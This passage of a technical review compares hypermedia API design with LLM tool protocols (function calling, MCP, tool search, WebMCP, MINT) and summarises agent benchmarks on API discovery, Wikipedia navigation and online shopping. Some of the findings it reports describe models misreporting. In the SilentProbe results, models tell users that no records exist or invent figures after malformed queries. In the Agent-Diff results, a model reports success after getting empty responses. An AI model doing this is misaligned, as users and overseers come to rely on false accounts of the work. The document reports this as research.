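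Somebody also has to write the descriptions. Verborgh and colleagues proposed a tool that records people using an API, groups similar responses and drafts rules from what they have in common. In their example, a person had to edit the draft of the upload rule to specify that the uploaded object had to be an image and that it was the same object as the one in the response.

The Thing Description is a standard format from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), meant mainly for connected devices. *Affordance Representation and Recognition for Autonomous Agents* (Gidey, Huber and colleagues, 2025) presents it as the most concrete standardized application of HATEOAS. A Thing Description lists a device's properties (state that a client can read or change), actions (functions the client can invoke) and events (notifications it can subscribe to). Its "protocol bindings" specify how to use each one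 over HTTP or another protocol.

Gidey and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an agent booking a hotel room finds a link labelled "Smart Room Controls" on the hotel's website. The link leads to a Thing Description that includes a thermostat and an action called "setTemperature". The agent could then offer to set the room's temperature before the guest arrives, although nobody programmed it for that hotel's thermostat. They also note that the agent still needs client software for the common protocols, and that a poorly written description can cause it to make errors.

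*Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) connects a language model to drones in this way. A directory holds the available Thing Descriptions, so during the mission the system can choose which device to use. Thing Descriptions also cover software, such as route planners, and abstract items, such as the state of the mission.

A Thing Description provides more of the interface than a bare link does, but it has no built-in equivalent of RESTdesc's postcondition. Its author can add preconditions and effects with other vocabularies. Otherwise, the client has to infer what an action will do to the room from a name such as "setTemperature".

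### What the model replaces, and what it guesses

A language model can often make that inference, which removes much of the need for formal rules. The workshop paper by Vachtsevanou and colleagues on lighting an office, mentioned above, lists seven ways a conventional agent can fail even when it has a formal description. In one, the agent knows how to switch a lamp on but not that a separate action sets the brightness, so the room stays too dark. In another, the lamp's description gives the purpose of an action only in an English comment, which the agent can't read.

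A language model can read the comment, and it has been trained on enough descriptions of lamps to look for a brightness setting. Other cases on the list depend on facts about the particular room. Reading on a tablet takes less light than reading on an e-ink reader, so the agent has to find out which device is in use. To convert a desired brightness in lux into a percentage for the lamp, it needs the lamp's brightness at full power. If the description doesn't give this, the model can still produce a plausible percentage, but it will be a guess. Two studies from 2026 measure what happens when such local facts are missing.

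### Connections that no interface states

*Semantic Network Management* (Martins, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines the standard interfaces for running mobile networks. Suppose an alarm goes off on a radio cell, and an operator wants to know which customers it affects. The alarm system, the network map and the service records may each identify the cell differently. Engineers usually work out which identifiers match and write the matches into code that outsiders never see.

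Researchers at Ericsson generated data for a synthetic 5G network, so they knew all 18 correspondences between its systems. Twelve were unstated, meaning both identifiers appeared in the data but nothing connected them. A client could derive none of the twelve from the published schemas, which declared only seven of the 34 steps between fields that those correspondences required.

They then gave an agent 72 diagnostic questions, twice each, on a small network and again on one with about 15 times as many files. The agent queried either the standard REST APIs or a graph database in which hand-written rules had already connected the records. It solved these shares of the tasks:

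| Model and network | REST APIs | Connected graph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, smaller | 86% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, larger | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1, smaller | 26% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1, larger | 18% | 30% |

The stronger model could work out most of the missing connections itself, but it needed about twice as many data requests to do so. On the larger network, this was no longer enough for questions about affected customers, and the model solved only 52% of them through the APIs. It had usually retrieved the necessary records, but they came in long listings. It would find one of the two nationwide services that used a faulty cell, miss the other, and so miss a customer. GPT-4.1 failed at an earlier step. It filtered records by identifiers they didn't contain, got empty results, and concluded that the fault affected nobody.

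The graph also used a different query language, so the connections may not account for the whole difference. Martins and colleagues do not resolve this. The result, obtained on synthetic data, also may not hold for a real network with equipment from several vendors.

The alarm could supply the missing knowledge through a hypermedia link to the cell's entry in the network map. However, whoever created the link would have to know which entry matched the cell, and the two systems may come from different companies. HATEOAS works best within one service, whose developers know how its parts are related.

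### Wrong values that cause no error

GPT-4.1 misread its empty results partly because a badly formed query can get the same response as a query with no matches. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in commercial APIs. Its first example is a search for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The service returned 28,417 people when the job level was written as "vp", but none when it was written as "vice_president", even though the status code was 200, which indicates success. When the range was written as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service returned 160,884 people, exactly as many as with no range at all, so it had apparently dropped the filter without reporting this.

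They first checked how often API descriptions would let software catch such mistakes, using 2,501 public documents in OpenAPI, a standard format for describing all the operations of an HTTP API. Of the 721,320 parameters in these documents, 7.5% had a list of allowed values, and 15.2% had at least one constraint that a program could check. In 40.1% of the documents, at least one constraint appeared only in prose.

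Next they sent 219 slightly altered requests to live services from 27 vendors. They excluded cases where the service correctly understood the altered value. All 111 bad requests led to an error when the schema contained a checkable constraint, but 44 of 61 failed silently when the constraint was only in prose. This difference comes mostly from validation by Monid, an intermediary that checked every request against the schema and produced 110 of the 111 errors, rather than from careful vendors. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with Monid.

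Finally, they gave ordinary search tasks to twelve language models. One field accepted eighteen department names, but its description gave only "executive" as an example. The models chose an invalid name in all 88 scored attempts. For two fields whose descriptions spelled out the accepted values, the models failed in only 9 of 178 attempts. Adding the full list of departments to the schema reduced the failures for that field to 0 of 89.

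Of 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the model tried a different value in only 11, and none of those tries found any records. In 41% of the 94, the model told the user that no matching records existed, and in 12% it made up a figure. Trying synonyms doesn't help much if the accepted term isn't one of them. Repeating the query without the suspect filter would at least show whether the filter caused the empty result.

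Undocumented values did no harm when they followed a well-known standard. One service listed no values for its language field, yet every model used codes such as "en" and "fr", which it had presumably learned in training. But a car search's description offered "used or new" without mentioning that the service also accepted "cpo", for certified pre-owned. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models chose "used" in all 23 attempts and got a normal-looking list of the wrong cars. Li and colleagues point out that their automatic test can't detect this error, because only someone who knows the user's goal can tell that the list is wrong.

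The percentages shouldn't be read as rates for APIs in general, because the live tests covered cheap, read-only services and all 88 failures involved one field from one vendor. Two other vendors produced no silent empty results. But the remedy applies directly to hypermedia. Web forms have long had drop-down menus, and if a server sends a list of permitted values with each form, the model can choose from the list and the harness can reject anything else. The list could also change with the state of the service, so that a coffee shop offers only the drinks it can currently make.

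### Discovery or memory?

Knowledge from training has mostly been a help so far, but it makes it harder to test whether a model can discover an interface. A model that uses a famous API correctly may have seen the API's documentation during training, along with thousands of programs that call it. The same doubt applies to HyperBrain's navigation of Wikipedia.

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, show how much a model can do from memory. They built copies of four business services (Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar) and gave nine models 224 tasks. In the basic condition, the prompt contained the service's name, its base address and general instructions, but no documentation. The models still scored between 38 and 88 out of 100. The researchers say the agent has to discover the operations by probing in this condition, but a model that learned Slack's API during training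 has few left to discover.

One of the services, Box, made it possible to separate the two. It released an API for "hubs", which are shared collections of content, in July 2025, after the training data of most of the tested models ended. Documentation raised scores by 19 points on tasks with hubs and by 3.4 points on other Box tasks. The two best models gained about 31 points on the hub tasks and did not improve on the others. In one run without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried an older Box feature called collections, got empty responses, and reported success anyway. This kind of test is useful only for a short time, because newer models may well have seen the hubs documentation in training.

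Renaming a familiar interface is a more durable approach. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, took about 1,000 requests, each with a list of at most ten tools that included the right one. They then changed the right tool's name, for example from `currency_conversion.get_rate` to `fx_historical_lookup`, but kept its description, so the prompt still contained the information needed to choose correctly. Two small models chose a wrong or nonexistent tool 19–23% of the time before the change and 48–50% after it. For four stronger models, the rate rose from 4–9% to 20–31%.

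The errors seem to come from habit. When Qi and colleagues removed the tool list and asked six models for a call, each model tended to produce the same tool name, in 61% to 78% of samples on average. Errors stayed low when this was the right tool. When it wasn't, models with stronger habits made more errors. Five published methods for reducing such errors lowered them for the original names but raised them for the new names. Memory can therefore make a model look better at discovery than it is when the service is familiar. It can also make the model worse at using an unfamiliar service.

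*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) uses this habit to choose tool names. Its method prompts a model many times to name a tool from its description, then renames the tool to the answer most similar to the others. A hypermedia service could name its link relations the same way. That would probably make the service easier to use, but less suitable for testing discovery.

The choice of new names matters for such a test. *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced function names with "func" and a number, and results became slightly worse on one dataset and much worse on two others. However, a model can remember a meaningful name or use it as a clue to what the function does, and this change prevented both. *EO-Gym* (2026), an environment for agents that work with satellite images, replaces only the first word of a name with a synonym, so that `compute_vegetation_mask` becomes `derive_vegetation_mask`.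 *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) leaves the documentation incomplete, so agents have to learn what the tools do by using them, which is closer to discovery. In all of these tests, the model has the tools from the start rather than receiving links along the way.

A test of discovery through links would need two versions of the same service, one with the names and addresses of a well-known API and one with invented names that are equally informative. Each version would run with and without links and forms in its responses, on the same tasks:

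| | Entry point only | Links and forms in responses |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known interface | Mostly memory | Memory and discovery together |
| Invented interface | Guessing | Discovery |

If S is the success rate, the benefit of discovery is the difference that links make on the invented interface:

$$D = S(\text{invented, links}) - S(\text{invented, none})$$

The benefit of memory is the difference that familiarity makes without links:

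$$M = S(\text{known, none}) - S(\text{invented, none})$$

The server should generate new addresses for every run, and the harness should record whether each address the model requests appeared in an earlier response. This would catch a model that guesses addresses correctly. At least one action should also have an unusual effect that the response states. For example, the invented coffee shop might charge the customer as soon as the order is placed, without a separate payment step. A model that acts from memory would order first and expect another chance to back out, while one that reads the response would check the price before ordering.

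## How do current tool protocols differ from hypermedia?

The coffee-ordering agent learned each action from the response before it. In most other designs, the agent chooses from a given list of tools. Hypermedia differs from these designs in three ways. The service writes the description of each action, the model receives these descriptions in each response, and the set of actions changes with the state of the task.

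### Descriptions written before the task

The simplest design is function calling with fixed schemas. In the version that OpenAI documents, the agent's developer usually sends the schemas with every request to the model. A schema for paying at the coffee shop might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "pay_order",
  "description": "Pay for an order with the customer's saved card.",
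  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "integer" },
      "amount":   { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

Here the agent's developer writes the description without the shop's involvement. The list changes with the state of the order only if the developer programs it to.

With OpenAPI, the service's provider writes the interface description, which a harness can convert into tool schemas automatically, but the description is the same for a paid order as for an unpaid one. An optional "links" feature lets the provider specify that the order number in one response serves as input to the payment operation. These links describe the API in general, so the client can't tell from them whether order 58 is payable now. Arazzo, a companion format, describes sequences of calls. Ton Donker, a systems architect quoted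 by Nordic APIs, recommends either Arazzo or hypermedia links for guiding agents through processes with many steps. Unlike hypermedia links, Arazzo requires the author to anticipate situations such as the busy shop and its pickup times.

An agent also has to find the OpenAPI document in the first place. The api-catalog standard gives every website a fixed address for a list of links to its APIs. Hugo (2025), in *API Discovery and Authentication for AI Agents*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), combines the catalog with two other standards:

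1. The agent fetches the catalog and picks an API that suits the task.
2. It follows a link to that API's OpenAPI document and works out which operations it needs.
3. It looks up the site's authorization server and gets an access token through OAuth 2.0, a standard way for users to let a program act on their behalf.
4. It calls the API.

Hugo argues in the draft that existing standards are sufficient and that newer protocols such as MCP add complexity. The draft was set to expire on 30 April 2026 and reports no tests. Its first two steps are hypermedia, since the agent starts at a known address and follows links. After that, the agent uses a fixed interface. If a site has no catalog, the agent may also guess common addresses such as `/openapi.json`.

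### Is a tool schema already a hypermedia control?

Darrel Miller's claim, mentioned earlier, is that a function description is already a hypermedia affordance and lacks only selection by application state. The two versions of "pay" make it possible to check this:

| | `pay_order` schema | Siren's "pay" action |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Name and description | Name and optional title |
| Input from the model | Order number and amount | Amount |
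| Method and address | In the harness's code | In the action |
| Which order it applies to | Any order | Order 58 |
| When it is valid | Unknown | When the server sent the response |

Miller is right to the extent that the model does much the same work with a tool protocol as with hypermedia. In either case, it reads a label, judges whether the action serves the goal, and fills in the input. The tool description lacks the method and address, but this hardly matters because the harness supplies them.

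The last row is the missing piece that Miller named. The row above it shows a second difference, which is that the schema describes a kind of action while the control describes one instance of it. With the schema, the model has to copy the order number, 58, from one step to the next and could write 57 by mistake. In another remark that Nordic APIs quotes, Miller values hypermedia for "accumulating the results of past choices". The address `/orders/58/payment` contains one such choice, the order. OpenAI's guide recommends something similar for ordinary functions. A refund function should take no order number if the developer's code already has it.

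It also matters who selects the actions. Miller observes that frameworks already do some of this, and that "if it moves into application code then you have a hypermedia-driven application". That is true only if the code belongs to the service. If the agent's developer does the filtering, the agent needs its own copy of the shop's rules, which can go out of date.

### Why MCP's list no longer follows the task

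The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, seems to be the natural place for a service to describe its own interface, because an MCP server publishes its own tool schemas. The harness sends a `tools/list` request, passes the schemas to the model, and forwards the model's choice as a `tools/call` request. The server's developer writes the descriptions, but that developer may be an outsider who built the server for another company's API.

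The list of tools can change during a task. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification in force since 28 July 2026, lets a harness subscribe to notices of changes. A notice contains no tools, so the harness has to request the list again. The list may change over time and may vary with the caller's authorization, but it must not vary between connections or "as a side effect of other requests" on the connection. A coffee shop therefore must not remove "cancel" in response to a payment, even if it sends a notice. In the notation used for the coffee order, an MCP list can depend on the user u but not on the task state s.

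Earlier versions of MCP allowed a tool call to change the list of available tools. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that ended this, gives the example of a database server. Once the agent called `connect_database`, two more tools, `query` and `list_tables`, appeared in the list. This relied on sessions, and harnesses didn't agree on what a session was. ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept one until the user closed the program. State created in one call could therefore be gone by the next.

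Sessions also made caching harder. An agent that started many subagents had to fetch every server's tool list again for each one, because the list might depend on the session. Alexander's solution is to always list `query` and require a connection number, which `connect_database` returns. If the model calls `query` before connecting, it gets an error with an instruction to connect first. A coffee shop would likewise always list `cancel_order` and return an error for a paid order.

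Few servers seem to have depended on the old behavior. In an automated survey of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, Alexander found that 90% did not refer to the session number in their own code and 2.5% stored application data under it. This evidence is indirect, because Alexander counted uses of sessions rather than tool lists that change.

Some developers wanted the tool list to change with the task. The program of the developers' conference MCP Dev Summit (2026) included an April talk on servers that control which tools the agent sees at each point, partly because agents were skipping required steps. The speaker was concerned about fields such as finance, where skipping a step can have serious consequences. But these servers needed the harness to act on notices that the list had changed, and some harnesses did not. In *MCP*, a thread on the code editor Cursor's user forum, a contributor described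 a server that first shows only a discovery tool and adds the others once the agent opts in. If the harness ignores the notice, the model sees only the discovery tool. The 2026 rules exclude this pattern anyway, because the agent's own request changes the list.

In other respects, the July release moved MCP closer to REST. The release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), highlights a "stateless protocol core" in which every request is self-describing and lists include caching hints. Fielding's constraints also include stateless requests and cacheable responses. In MCP, these two constraints conflict with state-dependent actions because the actions are in a separate list. A hypermedia server includes the actions in its response about order 58, which has to reflect the order's state anyway, so the server needs no session to choose the right ones.

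### Next steps inside a tool's result

The result of an MCP tool call can include links to resources, each with an address, a name and optionally a description. The linked resources need not appear in any list, so the agent may first learn of them from the result. The links are hypermedia in the full sense, but they lead to things the agent can read, not to actions it can take.

A result can also be a request for more input. The server returns a message and a form, and the harness repeats the original call with the answers attached. At the busy coffee shop, `pay_order` could return a form for the pickup time, which the harness would show to the user. The form resembles one on a web page, but it only completes the call the model has already chosen and doesn't offer alternatives.

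MCP has no standard field for the actions that are possible now. Kin Lane, who writes API Evangelist and runs an API search engine called APIs.io, has added one to that service. Lane (2026), in *Next MCP API Design*, describes a list called "next" that accompanies each result. At the coffee shop, the result for order 58 could include this:

```
"next": [
  { "id": "pay", "label": "Pay 4.20 for order 58",
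    "tool": "pay_order",
    "args": { "order_id": 58, "amount": 4.20 } },
  { "id": "cancel", "label": "Cancel order 58 before payment",
    "tool": "cancel_order",
    "args": { "order_id": 58 } }
]
```

The server builds the entries from the record it is returning, leaves out those that lead nowhere, and usually offers three or four. Each entry on APIs.io also has a price, partly because Lane hopes to sell paid plans. When there is no next step, the server sends an empty list with a reason, because Lane found that a model treats a missing list as an oversight and keeps trying. A reason would also help with the unexplained missing links discussed earlier. The server repeats the whole list as plain text, since in Lane's experience models often skip nested JSON.

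Lane deliberately avoided hypermedia formats and writes that a model "is not a hypermedia client", because it needs a tool name and complete arguments instead of an address and a link relation. This is a difference of format, since the server still provides the choices, bases them on the current record, and fills in their details. Therefore, "next" supplies both things that the plain `pay_order` schema lacked.

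Lane's suggestions also fall short of Fielding's rule because all the tools are in the fixed list as well. The model can ignore the suggestions, and a suggestion can't introduce a tool that the list lacks. Lane's evidence is personal experience with Claude on a search service, where a bad choice does little harm. One suggestion was labelled as a way to see the checks behind a rating, but its tool had never returned that information. Lane has since added a test that compares every label with what its tool returns.

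### Searching for tools and reading instructions

A long list of schemas takes up context and makes it harder for the model to choose a tool, so several products load schemas only on demand. With OpenAI's *Tool search*, the model first sees brief descriptions, often one for a whole group of functions. When it needs a tool, it runs a search, and the matching schemas are added to its context. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* returns the three to five most relevant tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) advice for client developers describes a similar sequence, in which the model searches a catalog, inspects one tool's full schema, and then calls that tool.

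In these standard setups, the harness or the model provider has every schema from the start. Anthropic's developers supply all the definitions up front, and an MCP harness fetches the complete list before hiding most of it from the model, so only the model discovers tools at runtime. The search ranks tools by relevance to a query, regardless of whether they would work at that moment. For example, a search for "cancel order" finds `cancel_order` just as easily after payment, even if the order can no longer be cancelled.

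A variant of OpenAI's tool search could come close to hypermedia. The developer's own program answers the search and may return tools that weren't in the original request, chosen according to the state of a project or a customer's account. That program could pass the search to the coffee shop, which would return the actions for order 58. The shop needs to withdraw "cancel" as much as it needs to add "receipt", but removing a tool is harder than adding one. A loaded tool remains callable in later turns, and removing it invalidates the model's cache of the conversation from that point on, which makes the next request slower and more expensive.

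MCP's maintainers are planning to let servers offer "a small entry point" and reveal more of their tools as the conversation narrows, according to an August post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This resembles Fielding's account of hypermedia, but the roadmap of 16 November (Model Context Protocol, 2026) says the mechanism is still to be defined and has to work with caching. The next specification is due on 30 March 2027. Revealing tools by topic would save context, but it would not make the available tools depend on the state of the task.

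Instruction files, such as skills, deliver descriptions as prose. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that anyone can write. The model sees a short summary at the start and reads the rest when a task requires it. A skill can include instructions for using hypermedia, as the hal-walk skill described earlier does. It can also list the MCP servers it needs, and the harness then connects to them only when the model uses that skill.

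An llms.txt file is a list of links that a website publishes to help models find relevant pages. The Model Context Protocol has one for its documentation, and the specification's page on tools begins with a note to read that file before exploring further. The links let a model navigate the documentation, but the linked pages describe the service in general. Neither those pages nor the llms.txt file change with the state of a particular order, such as when a customer pays for a coffee.

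### Tools declared by a web page

WebMCP, a proposed browser standard, lets a page's script register tools with the browser. Each tool has a name, a description, an input schema and a function that runs in the page. An agent in the browser can call the tools while the page is open. The script can also add and remove tools, so the shop's page could offer "cancel" for an unpaid order and remove it after payment. A call to "cancel" would then fail, even if the model still had the old description in its context.

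Used like this, WebMCP matches hypermedia on all three questions. The description comes with the page, changes with the state, and is written by the service. The page delivers it through a script, which is compatible with Fielding's style because that style allows servers to send code to clients. But the site's developers have to choose to use WebMCP this way. If they registered the same ten tools on every page, the agent would again have a fixed list.

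### MINT

Mark Marron, a computer scientist at the University of Kentucky, objects that modern services separate their documentation from the running program, whereas REST originally put the description of an operation together with the means of invoking it. Marron (2026), in *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem*, proposes a server platform named MINT to reunite them. Every MINT server has three standard addresses for discovery:

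- `/actions` returns a compact list of the operations open to the caller, with their inputs, comments and the conditions that must hold before and after each call.
- `/actions/{endpoint}` returns the details of one operation, including examples, usual patterns of use and links to related resources.
- `/search` takes a question in plain language.

In simplified notation, the shop's entry for cancelling might be:

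```
cancel(order)
  requires  order.status = "unpaid"
  ensures   order.status = "cancelled"
```

The list leaves out operations the caller has no permission to use, but otherwise this entry stays the same after the customer has paid. The server publishes the condition for the action instead of withdrawing it. RESTdesc's rules had the same form and let a reasoner plan several requests ahead. A client that reads MINT's conditions could see before paying that it will no longer be able to cancel, and would know afterwards why cancelling fails. Siren's responses give neither piece of information unless the shop adds it as text.

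Marron's example is a bank transfer. The amount must be within the user's payment limit, or the server's event log must contain the user's approval of that payment. The server checks this when the call arrives. A separate program can also check the agent's plan beforehand and report to the agent which condition the plan doesn't meet.

The disadvantage is that the client has to combine the conditions with the current state to work out which actions are valid now, while a Siren response lists them. As with RESTdesc, somebody also has to write complete and correct conditions. Marron has released experimental versions of the software but reports no experiment on MINT, so it is unknown how well models would use the conditions.

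### Remote procedure call with a directory?

A skeptic could say that a typed list of tools is just an old technique, remote procedure call (RPC), with a directory added. MCP's messages use JSON-RPC, a standard format for such calls. `tools/list` is the directory, and `tools/call` invokes a function by name on a particular server. Fielding classed SocialSite's interface as RPC for much the same reason. All MCP servers accept the same kind of message, but a name such as `create_basket` has meaning only on the server that defines it.

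This describes the protocol correctly, but the old complaint that RPC clients break when function names change applies less to a model, because it reads the names from the list. If the shop renames `pay_order`, the agent can often continue once it has the new list, though the renaming tests by Qi and colleagues suggest that it will make more mistakes. The problem returns when somebody saves a tool name in a skill or a recorded script.

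The skeptic has a stronger point about connections between services. A web address works from anywhere, so the coffee shop's response can link to a courier's tracking page even if the client has no prior information about the courier. MCP tool names are unique only within one server. Lane's "next" list could name a courier's tool, but the model could call it only if the harness were already connected to the courier's server. A harness can keep a registry of servers and connect to them when needed, but then the harness's owner decides which services the agent can reach. Some owners will prefer that, but it is more closed than the web, where the author of any page can link to any other.

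### Which designs satisfy the constraint?

Under a strict reading of Fielding's rule, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | When the model gets the description | Do the actions follow the task's state? | Who writes it | Does it satisfy the constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siren | With each response | Yes | Service | Yes |
| WebMCP | With each page | If the page's script updates them | Service | Yes, if the script updates them |
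| MCP with Lane's "next" | Tools at the start, next steps with each result | The suggestions do | MCP server's developer | In part |
| MINT | Summary first, details on request | No, but the conditions refer to it | Service | In part |
| api-catalog with OpenAPI | After following links to it | No | Service | Only until the agent reaches the API |
| MCP's `tools/list` | Usually at the start, and again after a change | No | MCP server's developer | No, runtime discovery only |
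| Tool search | When the model searches | Only if the developer programs this | Mostly the agent's or MCP server's developer | No, runtime discovery only |
| Skills and llms.txt | When the model opens the file | No | Anyone for skills, the site for llms.txt | No, discovery of instructions |
| OpenAPI alone | Before the first call | No | Service | No |
| Function calling | With each request to the model | Only if the developer programs this | Agent's developer | No |

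The rating for "next" is the most debatable. Fielding's rule is that the client chooses from the transitions the server provides for its current state. Lane's suggestions describe those transitions, but they appear next to a longer tool list that doesn't, since it still contains "cancel" after payment. If any option provided by the server counted, plain MCP would also pass, and so would a server that hands over its OpenAPI document on the first request. A harness could mostly enforce this rule by accepting only calls that appear in the latest "next" list, but it would also block any useful step that the server's developer failed to suggest.

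## Can models find their way through a service by links?

A service that follows Fielding's rule is still of little use to an agent that picks the wrong links. HyperBrain's demonstration on Wikipedia suggested that a model can pick the right ones, but did not show how often it does. Later studies counted successes and failures, but on Wikipedia and shopping sites rather than on hypermedia APIs. Those sites are also hypermedia, since their pages offer links and forms, but they were written for people, and following a link on Wikipedia only opens another article.

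### Finding the page and calling the tool

An agent can fail by never reaching the right page, or by misusing a tool once it gets there. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Amazing Agent Race*, tried to measure these two failures separately. Each of their 1,400 puzzles gives the agent a Wikipedia article to start from and a riddle that describes a series of steps without naming any article or tool. The agent might have to work out which town the riddle describes, look up its elevation through a map service, combine that with a date from another article, and reduce the result to a single digit. It has 19 tools and ten minutes. In 800 puzzles the steps form a straight line, with an average of 5 stops at the easiest level and 24 at the hardest. In the other 600 they branch and merge, with 8 to 33 stops.

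Anthropic's Claude Code with the Sonnet 4 model had the best result, solving 37.2% of the linear puzzles. OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 solved 37.1%, and guessing random digits would be right 10% of the time. On the easiest linear puzzles, Codex fetched 89% of the required pages and ran 83% of the required tool sequences. On the hardest, it fetched 37% of the pages but still ran 49% of the tool sequences. In a simpler harness than Codex, GPT-5.4 found nearly as many of the required pages overall (58% instead of 60%) but completed far fewer tool sequences (51% instead of 66%).

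Kim and colleagues also sorted the attempts of Codex with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini by what went wrong:

| Outcome | Linear puzzles | Branching puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, under half of the required pages visited | 30.9% | 47.3% |
| Wrong answer, enough pages but under half of the tool sequences | 8.6% | 3.8% |
| Wrong answer, at least half of both | 27.4% | 18.2% |
| Correct answer | 33.1% | 30.7% |

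They conclude that agents are strong at using tools and weak at navigating. The table exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because an attempt that failed at both counts only as a navigation failure. The measure of tool use is also lenient, since it checks whether the agent called the expected tools but not whether it gave them the right input. In one puzzle with 36 stops, the agent visited only one of the 14 required pages but still got a perfect score for tool use, because it had called every expected tool, even though it used them on the wrong pages.

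Even so, other evidence also shows a difference between finding a tool and calling it correctly. In *LiveMACE* (2026), a test of agents in changing markets, Qwen3-Max scored only 0.736 out of 1 for finding suitable tools, but 97.8% of its calls were valid. GPT-5.4 did well at both, with 0.920 and 99.8%. In the Wikipedia puzzles, too, more than 98% of the calls were well formed. Siren's actions help a client construct a valid request, but models given a schema already do that reliably and are less reliable at choosing what to request.

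However, the puzzles are a loose test of following links, because they mostly measure whether an agent can find information from a vague description. The agents had a web search tool and could fetch any address, so they did not have to use the links on a page. The riddles also hide the names of the articles, whereas a coffee shop labels its payment link "pay". In 14–21% of all attempts at the branching puzzles, the agent answered correctly after visiting fewer than 30% of the required pages, usually because it could guess a tool's input from the riddle. At the hardest level, such shortcuts made up 88% of the correct answers.

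### Choosing only from the links on a page

The Wikipedia benchmark mentioned earlier is closer to Fielding's rule and resembles the stricter harness described earlier, because the model can only choose a link and can't search or make up an address. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the titles of its current and target articles, the pages it has visited and up to 50 links. The model answers with the number of a link and has 30 steps to reach the target.

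The 450 games fall into three levels according to the length of the shortest route:

| Model | 3–4 links | 5–6 links | 7–8 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 96% | 70% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 60% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 57% | 16% |
| Llama 3 70B | 85% | 39% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65% | 9% | 0% |

These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may well do better on the long routes. How they failed is more informative than their exact scores. They usually began with a sensible plan, such as moving from an obscure article to a broad one with many links. When the plan didn't work, they kept returning to the same pages. Gemini 3 revisited a page in 86% of the hardest games and won only 10% of those, but it won all the hard games in which it did not repeat a page. In one game it spent most of the last 23 steps switching between the articles on two neighboring places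 in India. This happened even though the prompt listed every page it had visited. In the games that Ziomek and colleagues read closely, the models nearly always wrote that they were repeating themselves.

An agent stuck in a loop on Wikipedia only wastes steps, but in a shop, a loop that includes an "order" action could place the same order several times. Ordinary software can easily detect repeated requests, so a harness could stop the agent or ask the user after the second one.

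The success rates for short routes are encouraging for hypermedia. The coffee order took only a few requests, and most responses offered two options instead of 50. But the games count as won even if the model takes a detour, and Gemini 3.1 needed an average of 1.5 extra steps in the easy games it won. In a service, an extra step could cancel an order the user wanted.

Ziomek and colleagues asked the models whether particular Wikipedia articles link to each other. Among models without special training in reasoning, those that knew more of the links tended to win more games. Reasoning models did up to 20 percentage points better than their knowledge of the links predicted, so planning matters too. These results limit the comparison with a new service, whose links no model has been trained on. A model would have to rely on planning and clear labels alone.

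The other concerns the number of links. When an article had more than 50, the benchmark kept only those closest to the target. When the selection was instead mostly random but still included the best link, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the middle level fell from 53% to 33%, although GPT-5 Mini's hardly changed. Some models may therefore need the server to leave out irrelevant options, as state-dependent controls do.

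*Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?* (Hickey, Knight and Bishop, 2026) used a similar but larger game, with more than six million English articles and a limit of 100 steps. It compared older models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, with nine people who played 109 games under a ten-minute limit. The best models reached the target about as often as the people did but took more steps. Ziomek and colleagues tested newer models on a set of popular daily games. GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 won every time and took fewer unnecessary steps than human players, but those games were easier than the easiest level of the team's own benchmark.

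Hickey and colleagues also tested programs that do no reasoning. They turn the summary of each linked article into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then follow the link whose numbers are closest to the target's. Many did about as well as the largest open models that answered without reasoning first. Even a method based on counting distinctive words worked well. The comparison slightly favors the simple programs, because they saw summaries and the language models saw only titles.

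Still, it shows that a client can get far on Wikipedia by matching similar texts. This would not help much with order 58, where "pay" and "cancel" are equally relevant and only the user's goal determines which is right. Gross's objection was about such decisions, which Wikipedia games hardly test.

### The same shops through four interfaces

Online shops do have actions with effects. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2026), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, set up four simulated shops with 4,421 offers taken from real ones, and gave agents the same tasks through four interfaces:

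- With HTML, the agent reads a text version of each web page, follows links and fills in forms.
- With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), it queries a search engine that has already indexed all four shops, and buys through functions written for the purpose.
- With MCP, each shop has its own tools for searching, filling a cart and checking out, and its own format for results.
- With NLWeb, each shop answers questions in plain language and returns products in a format that all the shops share. Purchases go through MCP tools.

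A task counts as complete only if the products the agent returns or adds to the cart are exactly the right ones. GPT-5 completed these shares:

| Type of task | Number of tasks | HTML | RAG | MCP | NLWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find all offers for a specified product | 23 | 74% | 83% | 87% | 87% |
| Find products that fit a vague description | 19 | 60% | 74% | 47% | 53% |
| Find the cheapest suitable offer | 26 | 75% | 72% | 69% | 65% |
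| Fill a cart or check out | 15 | 67% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| All tasks | 83 | 69% | 79% | 73% | 73% |

MCP's overall lead over HTML is only four points, and it comes entirely from exact searches and purchases. On vague requests and price comparisons, GPT-5 did better by browsing than through either MCP or NLWeb. But the smaller GPT-5-mini completed only 32% of the vague tasks by browsing, compared with 53% through MCP and 63% through NLWeb.

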